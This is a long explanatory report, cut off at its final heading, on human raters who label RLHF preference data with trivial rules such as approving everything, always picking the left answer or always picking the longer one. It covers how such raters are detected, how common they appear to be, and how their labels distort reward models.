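# Detecting Rubber-Stamp and Degenerate Strategies Among Human Raters in Preference Data

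## What is preference data, and what does a degenerate rater do to it?

Preference data is a collection of human judgements about a language model's answers. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude pay people to make these judgements, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind of answer people preferred. This report calls these people *raters*; the literature also calls them annotators, labelers or workers. Most raters read the answers and judge them, but some follow a trivial rule instead, such as approving everything, always choosing the answer on the left, or always choosing the longer one. A rule like this, which ignores the quality of the answers, is a degenerate strategy. The labels it produces look like any other rater's in the recorded data.

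Human judgement is still part of the process in 2026, although models now supply many labels. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read a real user's prompt, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique a set of ChatGPT replies. Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review too. Nobody outside the companies knows what share of the data comes from people rather than AI.

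### From a click to a trained model

The usual unit is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer the rater preferred. The rating form varies. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shows a five-point scale that runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has no midpoint, so raters can't choose a tie. Anthropic, like others, then discarded the strength of the preference and kept only which answer the rater preferred.

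In other preference data, the rater judges one answer at a time, giving it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or a score from 1 to 5. Developers can turn scores into pairs by matching the highest-scored answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-scored one. Some training algorithms, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), can use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without pairing them.

The standard procedure for learning from such labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, raters compare outputs. Second, where several raters judged the same item, the developers combine their labels, for instance by majority vote. Third, they train a reward model, which reads a prompt with an answer and returns a single number. Fourth, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and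 reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty that keeps it close to its starting point. Developers use a reward model because raters never see most of the answers that need scoring, so any pattern it learns from the labels also affects the scores of answers that nobody judged.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the last two steps. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. It needs no separate reward model but still depends on the raters' choices.

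### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from clicks to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the forecast is that 73 raters in 100 will prefer A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same forecast, because only the difference counts.

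Training compares the forecast with what the rater did. The loss for one pair, in the form that Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, give, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the rater picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater picks B, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The size of the gradient with respect to the score difference equals the probability the model gave to the response the rater did not pick, which is 0.27 after a vote for A and 0.73 after a vote for B. The surprising label therefore produces a gradient almost three times as large as the expected one, whether it came from a careful rater who spotted an error in A or from someone who always clicks on the right.

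The formula doesn't tie the score to quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the reward as standing for whatever aspects of the answer the rater uses. The score therefore measures length when raters choose answers by length.

### The degenerate strategies

Each strategy leaves a different trace, and the trace depends on whether the rater compares two answers or marks one at a time.

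| Strategy | Trace in preference pairs | Trace in single-answer ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber-stamping: approve everything | No direct equivalent; "tie" every time, where the form has a tie | An unbroken run of thumbs-up or top scores |
| One fixed rating, such as always 3 | The same point on the scale every time | Scores with no spread |
| Position rule | One side wins every time | None if answers appear alone; if several share a screen, the score follows the slot |
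| Length rule | The longer answer wins every time, on either side | Scores rise with word count |
| Other surface rules: lists, confident tone, agreement with the user | The answer with the feature wins whenever only one has it | Scores follow the feature |
| Random choice | Sides split about evenly, and so do right and wrong choices | Scattered scores that bear no relation to the answers |
| Inverted choice | The worse answer wins more often than chance | Good answers score low, bad ones high |

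Unlike the other strategies, rubber-stamping is impossible in a forced choice between two answers, because preferring one means rejecting the other. A rater who would approve everything on a thumbs-up form without reading needs another shortcut when shown a pair, and the easiest are always picking the same side or picking at random. The same indifference can therefore appear as rubber-stamping in one dataset and as a position rule in another. The effect of a fixed rating also depends on the form. Always pressing 3 on the five-point preference scale declares every pair a tie. On the eight-point scale, 3 is on A's side, so once the developers reduce the ratings to a winner and a loser, the data shows the rater always picking A.

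When scores are converted to pairs, a rubber-stamper's effect depends on whether one rater scored every answer to a prompt. If one rater gives them all a 5, no answer ranks above another and no pair results, so the rater wastes money but does no harm. If different raters score different answers, an answer that a rubber-stamper gave a 5 is preferred to one that a careful rater gave a 3, and the resulting pair reflects who did the scoring.

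Constant answers are often easy to spot by eye, but they can still pass an accuracy check. If 80 answers in 100 deserve approval, a rubber-stamper, who approves everything, is right 80 times. *How Much Spam Can You Take?*, by Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff, describes this problem in an older kind of rating work, where people judged on a five-point scale how well a document matched a search query. The raters it calls uniform spammers mostly repeated two of the five labels and seldom switched between them. Such a rater does well on checks by choosing the most common label, and can reduce the average distance from the right answer by choosing the middle one. The random spammers in the same data were not quite random, since they tended to avoid the ends of the scale, as people do when they want to look plausible.

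When the interface shuffles the sides, a rater who always clicks left picks the better answer half the time, the same as a rater who flips a coin. The share of left clicks distinguishes them, since it is 100 per cent for the first rater and about 50 per cent for the second.

Surface rules are harder to catch because surface features often correlate with quality. Min and colleagues define length bias as a preference for longer answers regardless of the quality of their content, and sycophancy bias as a preference for answers that agree with the user or flatter, even when they are inaccurate or unhelpful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, adds confidence bias, where raters prefer a fluent wrong answer to a right one. Lambert mentions formatting habits and prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer disproportionately influences the verdict. Suppose the longer answer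 is better in 60 pairs out of 100. A rater who always picks the longer answer then gets 60 right without reading any of them, and looks like a mediocre but honest worker.

The effect on the data is easiest to see by counting. Take the pair above, where 73 careful raters in 100 choose A, and replace 40 of the 100. The 60 who remain give A about 44 votes. If the 40 newcomers flip coins, they add 20 more, and A still wins with 64. The same holds on average for a position rule with shuffled sides. If the 40 follow a length rule and B is longer, they add none, and the worse answer wins by 56 to 44. Coin flips can shrink A's lead but, on average, cannot reverse it. A shared surface rule can, and collecting more labels from the same mix of people does not help. (How far a reward model follows such a shift is an empirical matter.)

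### Why a rater would do this

The most obvious reason is money. Many platforms pay by the task, so a rater who spends ten seconds on a comparison earns several times as much per hour as one who spends a minute. *Increasing cheat robustness of crowdsourcing tasks* (Eickhoff and de Vries, 2012) describes a significant share of workers as mainly interested in giving quick, generic answers to save time and so earn more.

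But a rater can end up following a rule without intending to cheat. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on data workers in the United States, lists unclear evaluation metrics, time pressure and inadequate training among their working conditions. Instructions can also be hard to apply. OpenAI told the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that raters given this instruction cannot tell whether to apply company policy, the community's standards or their own sense of the words. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that one rater may read "helpful" as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. A rater who doesn't know what to look for may well judge by visible features, such as length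 or a tidy list.

Some answers are also too hard to judge. A rater who compares two summaries of a long document often cannot read the document, and both summaries may sound fine. Other answers give the rater nothing to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a routine greeting, which the rater must score despite having no preference about it. They connect such cases with what survey researchers call non-attitudes. People who hold no opinion on a question usually answer it anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and on some political questions the same person's answers a few months apart were close to random. The argument is strongest for vague or value-laden questions, and Ghafouri and colleagues grant that raters probably do have real preferences when one answer is clearly better.

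Raters in the same workforce share pay, deadlines and instructions, so many may drift towards the same shortcut. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) make a similar argument about stress in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Averaging weakens the effects of raters' states on their judgements if those effects are independent and have no particular direction, but it does not remove a persistent bias caused by working conditions. They present this bias as a hypothesis to test and have not shown that it occurs, but the statistical point applies to any shortcut that raters share.

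### Pure rules, partial tendencies and the test that separates them

Few raters follow one rule consistently. Vuurens and colleagues found some who gave useless answers to most questions and proper answers to a few, perhaps the easy ones or those that looked like a test. Many conscientious raters also slightly prefer long responses. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) warns that any definition of "spammer" includes some raters and excludes others, and that the boundary is unclear. It helps to ask the narrower question of how a rater's choices depend on the quality of the responses.

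Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, put a number on this dependence by adding one parameter per rater to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

The parameter β describes how reliable a rater is. With β = 1, the rater follows the scores as the ordinary model assumes. With β = 0, the rater picks each answer half the time, whatever the scores. With β = −1, the rater tends to pick the lower-scoring answer. We can model a preference for length by adding a bonus for the longer answer inside the brackets of σ. Suppose a rater has β = 1 and a length bonus of 0.5, and A scores one point higher than B. The rater picks A 82 per cent of the time when A is longer and 62 per cent when A is shorter, so both quality and length affect the choice. A rater who judged only by length would always pick A when it was longer, never pick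 it when it was shorter, and have no basis for choosing between answers of equal length.

A rater's strategy is therefore degenerate if their choices do not change when the quality of the answers varies while side, length and other surface features stay fixed. If quality affects the choices only weakly, the rater is biased or careless, but the labels still carry information.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of methods for combining labels from many people, gives a version for fixed categories. It uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often a rater gives each label for each true label. When every column is the same, the rater's answers have the same distribution whatever the truth is. This is true of someone who approves 90 per cent of both good and bad answers, and of someone who always clicks left. The test misses a rater who always picks the longer answer.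 Longer answers are often better, so the columns differ a little, which is why the surface features have to stay fixed.

Inverted choice does not strictly meet the criterion, because an inverted rater does respond to quality, but in the wrong direction. An analyst who knew this could flip the labels and use them. The review therefore distinguishes spammers, who make no effort, from adversaries, who answer wrongly on purpose. A rater who misread the scale would produce the same pattern of labels as an adversary.

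The criterion also does not depend on honesty. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors lost their jobs for having AI do the work. They broke the rules, but if the AI's judgments track the quality of the answers, the labels are not degenerate, though they may have other problems. Disagreement with other raters is not by itself a sign of degenerate rating either, since a rater with unusual tastes may read every word and still side with the minority.

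The test is hard to apply because no dataset records true quality. Public datasets often lack much more. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk observe that an analyst typically gets the prompts, answers and labels, often a timestamp, and only sometimes a rater identifier.

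## How common are such raters in practice?

No reliable figure exists for the share of degenerate raters in the data that trains commercial chatbots. The available evidence consists of developers' descriptions of how they chose raters, counts of people whom researchers removed from studies, and accounts from contractors and journalists. The most reliable numbers come from work that only loosely resembles rating chatbot answers.

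### What developers have disclosed

In 2022 Anthropic and OpenAI described nearly opposite approaches to selecting raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic recruited mainly on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. From the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80 per cent of the data, the researchers kept those who wrote sophisticated and varied messages to the model. They also banned a small number of workers for very poor work. They guessed that people who write well and hold interesting conversations would also tend to judge answers well, and they did not filter raters by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality.

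This check would miss a rater who writes lively messages and then always clicks on the left answer. The researchers later compared their own choices with the raters' and found that they matched about 63 per cent of the time, which the researchers called poor. Very different workforces could produce that figure. If careful raters match the researchers 75 per cent of the time and raters who choose at random match them 50 per cent of the time, an even mix of the two would match them 62.5 per cent of the time. A workforce in which everyone reads everything but has a different idea of "helpful" might also produce that result, and Anthropic largely left raters to interpret the word.

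When a few raters produce most of the labels, the share of raters who follow a rule can differ greatly from the share of labels that come from one. If twenty people produce 80 per cent of a dataset, each contributes 4 per cent on average, so one degenerate rater among them could do more damage than dozens who label only occasionally.

OpenAI tested raters for InstructGPT before hiring them. By Coyne's account, agreeing with the company's researchers less than 75 per cent of the time counted against candidates but did not automatically disqualify them, and the researchers also scored their written replies to sensitive prompts. A threshold like this stops most raters who follow a trivial rule. If the test had 40 pairs, a candidate who guessed at random would reach 75 per cent about once in 900 attempts. A candidate who always picked the longer answer, where that was right 60 per cent of the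 time, would reach it about once in 28 attempts. But candidates have a strong reason to read carefully during the test, so it measures whether they can do the work rather than whether they will keep doing it. It also turns away careful people whose values differ from the developer's.

Mercor, which hires contractors to review ChatGPT material, told Cox in September 2026 that its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. Cox also obtained instructions for contractors who check other contractors' work on OpenAI projects. These reviewers must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and must not tell a suspect what gave them away. Neither Mercor's statement nor the instructions give the number of people caught.

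### Counts from recent studies

The closest thing to a direct count comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 crowd workers each answered a yes-or-no question about 20 political texts, and three gave the same answer all 20 times. That is 1.8 per cent, though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 5 per cent. All 165 workers had approval ratings of at least 95 per cent on earlier jobs and had passed attention and bot checks, so this is the rate after screening. The count also leaves out less visible strategies, such as clicking at random.

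Random clicking does occur. *Generalizing Hate Speech Detection Using Multi-Task Learning* (2022), which also used MTurk, reports random choice and the use of only one or two categories as the most common kinds of bad work encountered. In 2026, a contractor who had rated outputs for several AI companies told Cox that they either chose at random without paying attention or deliberately picked the worst answer. This single anonymous account shows that random and inverted raters exist in commercial preference work, but not how many there are.

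Most studies report only how much data they removed. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, one written with access to facts about the participant and one without. The researchers removed 151 of 972 judgements (15.5 per cent) for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. An attention check tests whether raters are reading, for instance by telling them which answer to select. Incomplete pairs are not evidence of careless rating, so 15.5 per cent overstates the amount of careless rating found, even if every other removal was justified.

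Other studies from 2026 removed anything from about 2 per cent of their raters to more than half, largely because their rules differed:

- *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) used contractors with a degree in the relevant subject, at $35 an hour. A separate team excluded one and kept 46. Putting that person's 14 reviews back moved the main result from 72.4 to 72.3 per cent.
- *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, excluded two candidates and kept six. One of the two had passed two attention checks out of three, which fell short of the required 80 per cent.
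- Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, asked people to decide what "they" meant in Reddit comments, and kept 18 of 41 crowd workers for one comparison. The rule dropped everyone who scored below chance on certain items, then dropped the lower half of those who remained.

Hartmann's second step discards half of the workers who reach it, regardless of how well they worked. It was meant to imitate a researcher who hires only the best assistants, so the 23 discarded workers can't all be counted as spammers.

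### Why exclusion rates are not prevalence rates

An exclusion rate mixes the raters a check catches with the careful ones it removes by mistake. If p is the share of degenerate raters, d the share of them that the check catches, and f the share of other raters that it wrongly fails, then

exclusion rate = p × d + (1 − p) × f.

An analyst cannot infer how common degenerate raters are from the exclusion rate alone, because that rate also depends on how accurate the check is. Suppose 10 in 100 raters are degenerate, and the check catches half of them and wrongly fails 5 per cent of everyone else. It removes between 9 and 10 people on average. If only 2 in 100 were degenerate, a check that caught half of them but wrongly failed 9 per cent of everyone else would also remove between 9 and 10.

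It is easy to remove honest raters by mistake. With three attention checks and a pass mark of 80 per cent, a rater who misses one check fails. Honest raters can also be inconsistent. Ten participants in the memory study judged the same pairs again after three days, and they preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 repeated comparisons. For pairs where they had first called one answer only slightly better, the figure was 59 per cent.

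Misunderstanding can look like carelessness too. *Auto-Features* (2026), which collected labels for equipment listed in car adverts, used Cohen's kappa to compare the answers of 44 rater identities with a language model's. Kappa is 0 when two sources agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Two identities scored 0.03 and 0.23 against the model, while human raters scored 0.64 against each other. After reading every affected record, the researchers concluded that both had misread the task.

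Attention checks also miss some careless raters. The second candidate excluded from the TikTok study had passed the checks, but agreed with the other raters at a kappa of only 0.13 on whether a comment was negative. In *MetaHarm* (2025), about 94 per cent of the MTurk workers passed five filter questions before labelling YouTube videos as harmful or harmless. Agreement among those who went on to label videos was 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that allows for more than two raters. The high pass rate did not guarantee consistent labels, though the low agreement doesn't prove spam, because harm is partly a matter of opinion.

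Two of the checks in these studies could miss bad raters. Hartmann's screening used four items with three possible answers each, so someone clicking at random would have a 41 per cent chance of getting at least two right, enough to pass the first cut. The original rule in *Auto-Features* flagged raters only if they did badly in comparison with both the language model and other people. Too few items had labels from more than one person, so the rule flagged nobody, and the researchers removed the two misreaders based on the model comparison alone.

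Finally, some datasets show no failures because the researchers replaced them. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about advertising in chatbot answers from 12 students and researchers, and gathered new labels for every record that failed one of two attention checks. This is sensible, but every record in the finished data passes, so the pass rate can't be used to estimate carelessness.

### Spam at labelling firms

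Press accounts suggest much higher rates on some commercial projects, though none gives a usable percentage. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises a 2025 investigation by *Inc.* magazine into Scale AI, a large labelling firm. According to internal documents, contractors on a programme that trained Google's models submitted large amounts of gibberish, wrong information and ChatGPT text between March 2023 and April 2024. A former manager recalled receiving 800 spammers in one batch. Some spammers the firm caught came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

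Scale AI disputed the story and said its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. Both accounts could be true, since spam could be common among contractors but rare in the delivered data. Much of the reported spam was also written text, where gibberish is easier to spot than a careless click.

虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site, reports that pay per item falls to between 1.5 and 3 yuan as an order passes through several layers of subcontractors, and that the workers at the bottom label the first 5 per cent of a batch carefully and pad out the rest. A buyer who checks only the start of the batch would therefore see excellent work. The sourcing is thin, and the figures should not be read as an industry average.

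In a Communications Workers of America survey of 160 data workers in the United States, 87 per cent said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of those with a target time per task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. These answers make such shortcuts more plausible, but the survey did not measure how many workers take them.

### Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

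Some contractors on OpenAI projects took a different kind of shortcut by using AI, and lost their jobs for it. One of them showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. One contractor said that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". Such projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, so "tons" could still be a small share of them.

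Most attempts to measure AI use among crowd workers have looked at writing tasks. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written responses. This is a share of researchers, not of workers, and it depends on how hard they looked; among those with more than five years' experience, it was 60 per cent. For workers, the paper cites a 2023 estimate that 30 to 40 per cent relied on language models to write text, and a 2025 study in which 34 per cent of participants on Prolific, a recruitment site, admitted using them for open-ended questions.

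These rates may not carry over to preference data. Clicking takes less effort than writing a paragraph, so raters gain less by delegating it, although comparing two long answers is tedious enough to tempt them. Detection is certainly harder. The researchers in the survey mostly relied on writing style and suspiciously fast completion, and the reviewers on OpenAI projects look for much the same things. A click has no writing style to check, so speed is the main clue left unless the rater must also write a critique.

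A rater who pastes every pair into a chatbot can pass ordinary quality checks, because a chatbot's choices, unlike those of a trivial rule, usually depend on the quality of the responses. Such a rater may agree with careful raters more often than a tired human does. However, raters who use the same chatbot all add its own preferences to the data.

Suppose three raters judge each pair and the majority decides. If one is careful and the other two flip coins, the careful rater's choice wins 75 per cent of the time, because it loses only when both coin flips go the other way. If the other two instead use the same chatbot and it always gives them the same answer, the chatbot's answer wins every vote. If the chatbot agrees with the careful rater on 70 per cent of pairs, the two datasets have similar error rates, 25 per cent with the coin-flippers and 30 per cent with the chatbot. But the coin-flippers'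 errors are random, while the chatbot's may all favour the same kind of answer. Raters also agree more often in the chatbot case, which makes the data look better.

Some of these biases are large. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three people judged whether facts about a user were relevant to a prompt, and marked about 20 per cent as relevant. Language models acting as judges marked between 40 and 60 per cent. In the memory study, automatic evaluators also chose answers that drew on personal facts substantially more often than the users did. If raters on a project like this used chatbots to choose their answers, the reward model would learn to favour more personal detail than people want.

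A language model can influence raters' labels even when the raters still make the final choice. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment with 410 raters, some of whom saw a model's suggested labels before choosing their own. These raters adopted the suggestions often enough to shift the overall distribution of labels towards the model's. They worked no faster but felt more confident, so their speed and self-reports would not have revealed the influence.

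### Why the true rate is hard to know

Only some public preference datasets, such as MultiPref and PRISM, record which rater gave each label. In the rest, outsiders can only examine the pooled labels. If 5 raters in 100 always click left and the rest have no preference for a side, the left answer wins 52.5 per cent of the time. A slight leftward habit shared by all 100 would give the same total. If equal numbers of raters always click left and always click right, their effects cancel out in the pooled labels.

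A rater account may not correspond to one person. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including an advert that showed the dashboard of an account at Outlier, a company owned by Scale AI. If a careful person passes the entrance test and then sells the account, or if several people share it, its record mixes different people's work and can look like one erratic rater.

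The labelling firms are better placed to count such raters, because they know which accounts they removed and why. But they rarely publish audits, and outsiders mostly learn about their internal records by accident. Business Insider, for example, reviewed 85 Scale AI documents that anyone with the link could open, according to TechRepublic. A vendor that reported a high rate of spam could also lose customers, even if it had caught the spam. According to the Chinese account, buyers check whether each vendor's data improves a model and permanently blacklist vendors whose data is poor.

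## How much do such raters distort a reward model?

Raters who choose at random shrink a better answer's lead, while raters who all follow the same length rule can reverse it. Simple algebra gives the size of each effect for any proportion of such raters. Experiments on reward models mostly agree with the algebra, though a few found effects that it doesn't predict.

### Random raters and position rules

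Let p be the chance that a careful rater prefers answer A to answer B, and let e be the share of labels that come from degenerate raters. A random rater picks A half the time, so the chance that a label favours A becomes

p′ = (1 − e)p + e/2.

If 80 per cent of careful raters prefer A and a fifth of the labels are coin flips, A wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1, or 74 per cent of the labels. More generally, if a share p of careful raters prefer A and a share e of the labels are coin flips, A wins a share p′ of the labels, where p′ − ½ = (1 − e)(p − ½). Random raters therefore pull every preference towards an even split by the same proportion, and A stays ahead unless every rater is flipping a coin.

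The developer needs extra labels to make up for this. The number of labels needed to tell a real preference from a tie grows with the inverse square of the vote share's distance from one half. With e = 0.2 that distance shrinks by a fifth, so the developer needs 1/0.8², or about 1.56, times as many labels for close pairs. For a pair that splits 80 to 20, the figure is nearer 1.9 because the votes also become more variable, but such lopsided pairs need few labels anyway.

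Random raters shrink the differences between scores less evenly, and they narrow the gap between a good answer and a terrible one the most. In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that one answer is preferred to the other. This difference falls from 1.39 to 1.05 when p falls from 0.8 to 0.74. For a near-certain preference of 0.99, it falls from 4.60 to 2.11, because no answer can win more than 90 per cent of the labels when a fifth of them are random.

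A position rule has the same effect if the interface shuffles the sides separately for each rater. If it shuffles only once per pair, raters who always click left all vote for the same answer to that pair, and a majority vote does not average out the error. If it never shuffles and one model's answers always appear on the left, these raters always vote for that model.

Most experiments simulate such raters by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a share f of the pairs in a finished dataset. This gives p′ − ½ = (1 − 2f)(p − ½), where p and p′ are the probabilities that a given answer is labelled as chosen before and after the swap. A random rater matches the careful choice half the time, so swapping 10 per cent of the labels does the same damage as having random raters supply 20 per cent of them.

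| Labels swapped | Equivalent share from random raters | What a preference of 80% becomes | Labels needed for a close pair, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 74% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 40% | 68% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 60% | 62% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 80% | 56% | 25 times |
| 45% | 90% | 53% | 100 times |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | No number is enough |

### Length rules

A rater who follows a length rule always picks the longer answer. Let p be the share of careful raters who prefer answer A, e the share of labels that come from raters who follow the length rule, and p′ the share of all labels that favour A. If A is longer, p′ = (1 − e)p + e. If A is shorter, p′ = (1 − e)p. Suppose 60 per cent of careful raters prefer the shorter answer and a fifth of the labels come from people who pick by length. The shorter answer then gets 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, of the labels, so it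 loses however many labels the developer buys from the same mix of raters.

If raters who always choose the longer answer supply a fraction e of the labels, a shorter answer needs the support of more than 1/(2(1 − e)) of the careful raters to win a majority. This threshold is 53 per cent when e is a twentieth, 56 per cent at a tenth and 62.5 per cent at a fifth. At one half, no shorter answer can win. A few such raters therefore reverse the result only for close pairs, but they change the margins for other pairs too. When two answers are equally good and e = 0.2, the longer one wins 60 per cent of the time, which a Bradley-Terry model fits as a bonus of about 0.41 points for length.

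The usual check on a reward model would not expose this distortion, because it relies on labels from the same raters. Developers typically hold back some labelled pairs and count how often the reward model agrees with the labels. On the pair above, a reward model that wrongly prefers the longer answer agrees with 52 per cent of the labels, while one that rightly prefers the shorter answer agrees with 48 per cent. Raters who choose at random lower both models' accuracy on held-back labels, but the better model still scores higher on average.

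### Raters who approve everything

For thumbs-up ratings, let q be the share of careful raters who approve an answer. If rubber-stampers supply a share e of the ratings, the approval rate becomes

q′ = (1 − e)q + e.

With e = 0.2, an answer that deserves 90 per cent approval gets 92 per cent, and one that deserves 30 gets 44. The worse answer gains more because it had more room to rise. The gap narrows from 60 points to 48, but the better answer still ranks higher as long as rubber-stampers supply the same share of ratings for both.

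Rubber-stampers can reverse the ranking of two models if they supply a larger share of the worse model's ratings. Suppose careful raters approve 70 per cent of one model's answers and 75 per cent of another's. If rubber-stampers, who approve everything, supply a fifth of the first model's ratings and none of the second's, the first model scores 76 per cent and appears better. If q₁ and q₂ are the careful raters' approval rates for the worse and better models, and only the worse model gets rubber-stamped ratings, it overtakes the better one when the share of those ratings exceeds (q₂ − q₁)/(1 − q₁), which is one in six here. This could easily happen if two labelling firms handled the two models, or if one model's answers came late in the batch, after the raters had stopped reading.

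If rubber-stamped ratings are spread unevenly over prompts but make up the same share of ratings for every answer to a given prompt, the ranking within that prompt survives. However, a developer who compares topics will find that the model appears strongest on those with the most rubber-stamping. Training methods that use thumbs-up ratings directly, such as KTO, would also count 44 per cent of the ratings on a poor answer as approval, compared with 30 per cent if all raters were careful.

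*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) comes closest to testing lenient rating. It trained reward models on graded labels and then shifted the grades systematically. Average accuracy on RewardBench, a set of pairs with a known better answer, was 0.843 without a shift and between 0.808 and 0.846 across all the shifts tested. Randomising a quarter of the labels gave 0.804, and randomising all of them gave 0.532, close to guessing. The results for shifted grades fit the algebra for evenly spread leniency. A test of the harmful case would concentrate the lenient grades on one model's answers.

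### Experiments that swap labels at random

Reward models tolerate a lot of random label error, at least when judged by which of two answers they score higher. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped a rising share of the labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. They report that performance is unaffected until 30 to 40 per cent of the labels are wrong, but some of their own results are worse than that. At 30 per cent, thirteen of the sixteen combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90 per cent of their best accuracy, but the worst kept only 79 per cent. A drop of that size would take a model from 70 per cent accuracy to about 55 per cent, when guessing gets 50 per cent.

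As the share of wrong labels rose, the reward models' predicted probabilities changed much sooner than their accuracy. The predicted chance that the better answer would win drifted towards 50 per cent, as the formula implies. Accuracy doesn't reflect this drift because it depends only on which answer has the higher score. On one dataset the noise even improved calibration. The average gap between a model's confidence and how often it was right fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

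Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the same split on Anthropic's public preference data, using about 161,000 training pairs and two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Swapping 10 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, and swapping 30 per cent lowered it by 4.5. The average score difference between chosen and rejected answers fell faster, halving at 16 per cent swaps for the small model and 33 per cent for the large one. The formula predicts halving at 25 per cent for close pairs. At 10 per cent swaps, the ranking differed from that of the model trained on unswapped labels on 11 per cent of the test pairs, but most of these changes cancelled out in the overall accuracy.

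Wu found that the correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent swapped at random. This does not follow from the algebra, which implies that random swaps should weaken everything the model learns, including any length bias. At 50 per cent, the labels contain no information, yet the model still tended to rank answers by length (a rank correlation of 0.39). That tendency must come from the model or the training procedure. Raters who choose at random may therefore produce a mild length bias in a reward model, even though their own choices have none.

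Wu tested whether the damage affects the language model's output by having each reward model pick the best of up to 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, then scoring the picks with the reward model trained on unswapped labels. That clean model's own picks scored 0.335 points higher than random picks, while those of the model trained on 50 per cent swaps scored no higher than random. Yet every corrupted reward model gave its own picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady progress.

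*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measures how label errors affect a language model trained directly on preference labels with DPO. In its fully artificial setting, a large reward model defines the correct preferences, and simulated raters judge pairs of summaries or chat replies with errors at a chosen rate. Below 30 per cent errors, each 10-point increase in the error rate lowered the trained model's win rate against its starting version by less than 10 points. Above 40 per cent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45 per cent errors but did harm at 50.

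The table above shows why the cliff occurs. Going from clean data to 30 per cent swaps raises the number of labels a close pair needs about sixfold, which many preference datasets can absorb. Going from 30 to 40 per cent quadruples that number, so a dataset of fixed size eventually becomes too small as swaps increase.

Gao and colleagues also varied the kind of error. One simulated rater made mistakes at random on any pair, and two others made them mainly on close pairs, where a tired person might also make mistakes. At the same overall error rate, the three did similar harm, so the researchers concluded that the rate matters rather than the type. This conclusion holds only for the types they tested, because none of their raters favoured a feature such as length, and each picked the better answer more often than not unless its labels were pure noise.

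Outside those limits, Wu found that reversing every label in the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the reward model's signal, while reversing those in the 30 per cent with the largest differences left it largely intact. A rater who reads the easy pairs and guesses on the hard ones makes errors in the same vulnerable pairs. But guessing gets only half of them wrong, so the experiment overstates the harm from such a rater.

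### Swapping labels by length

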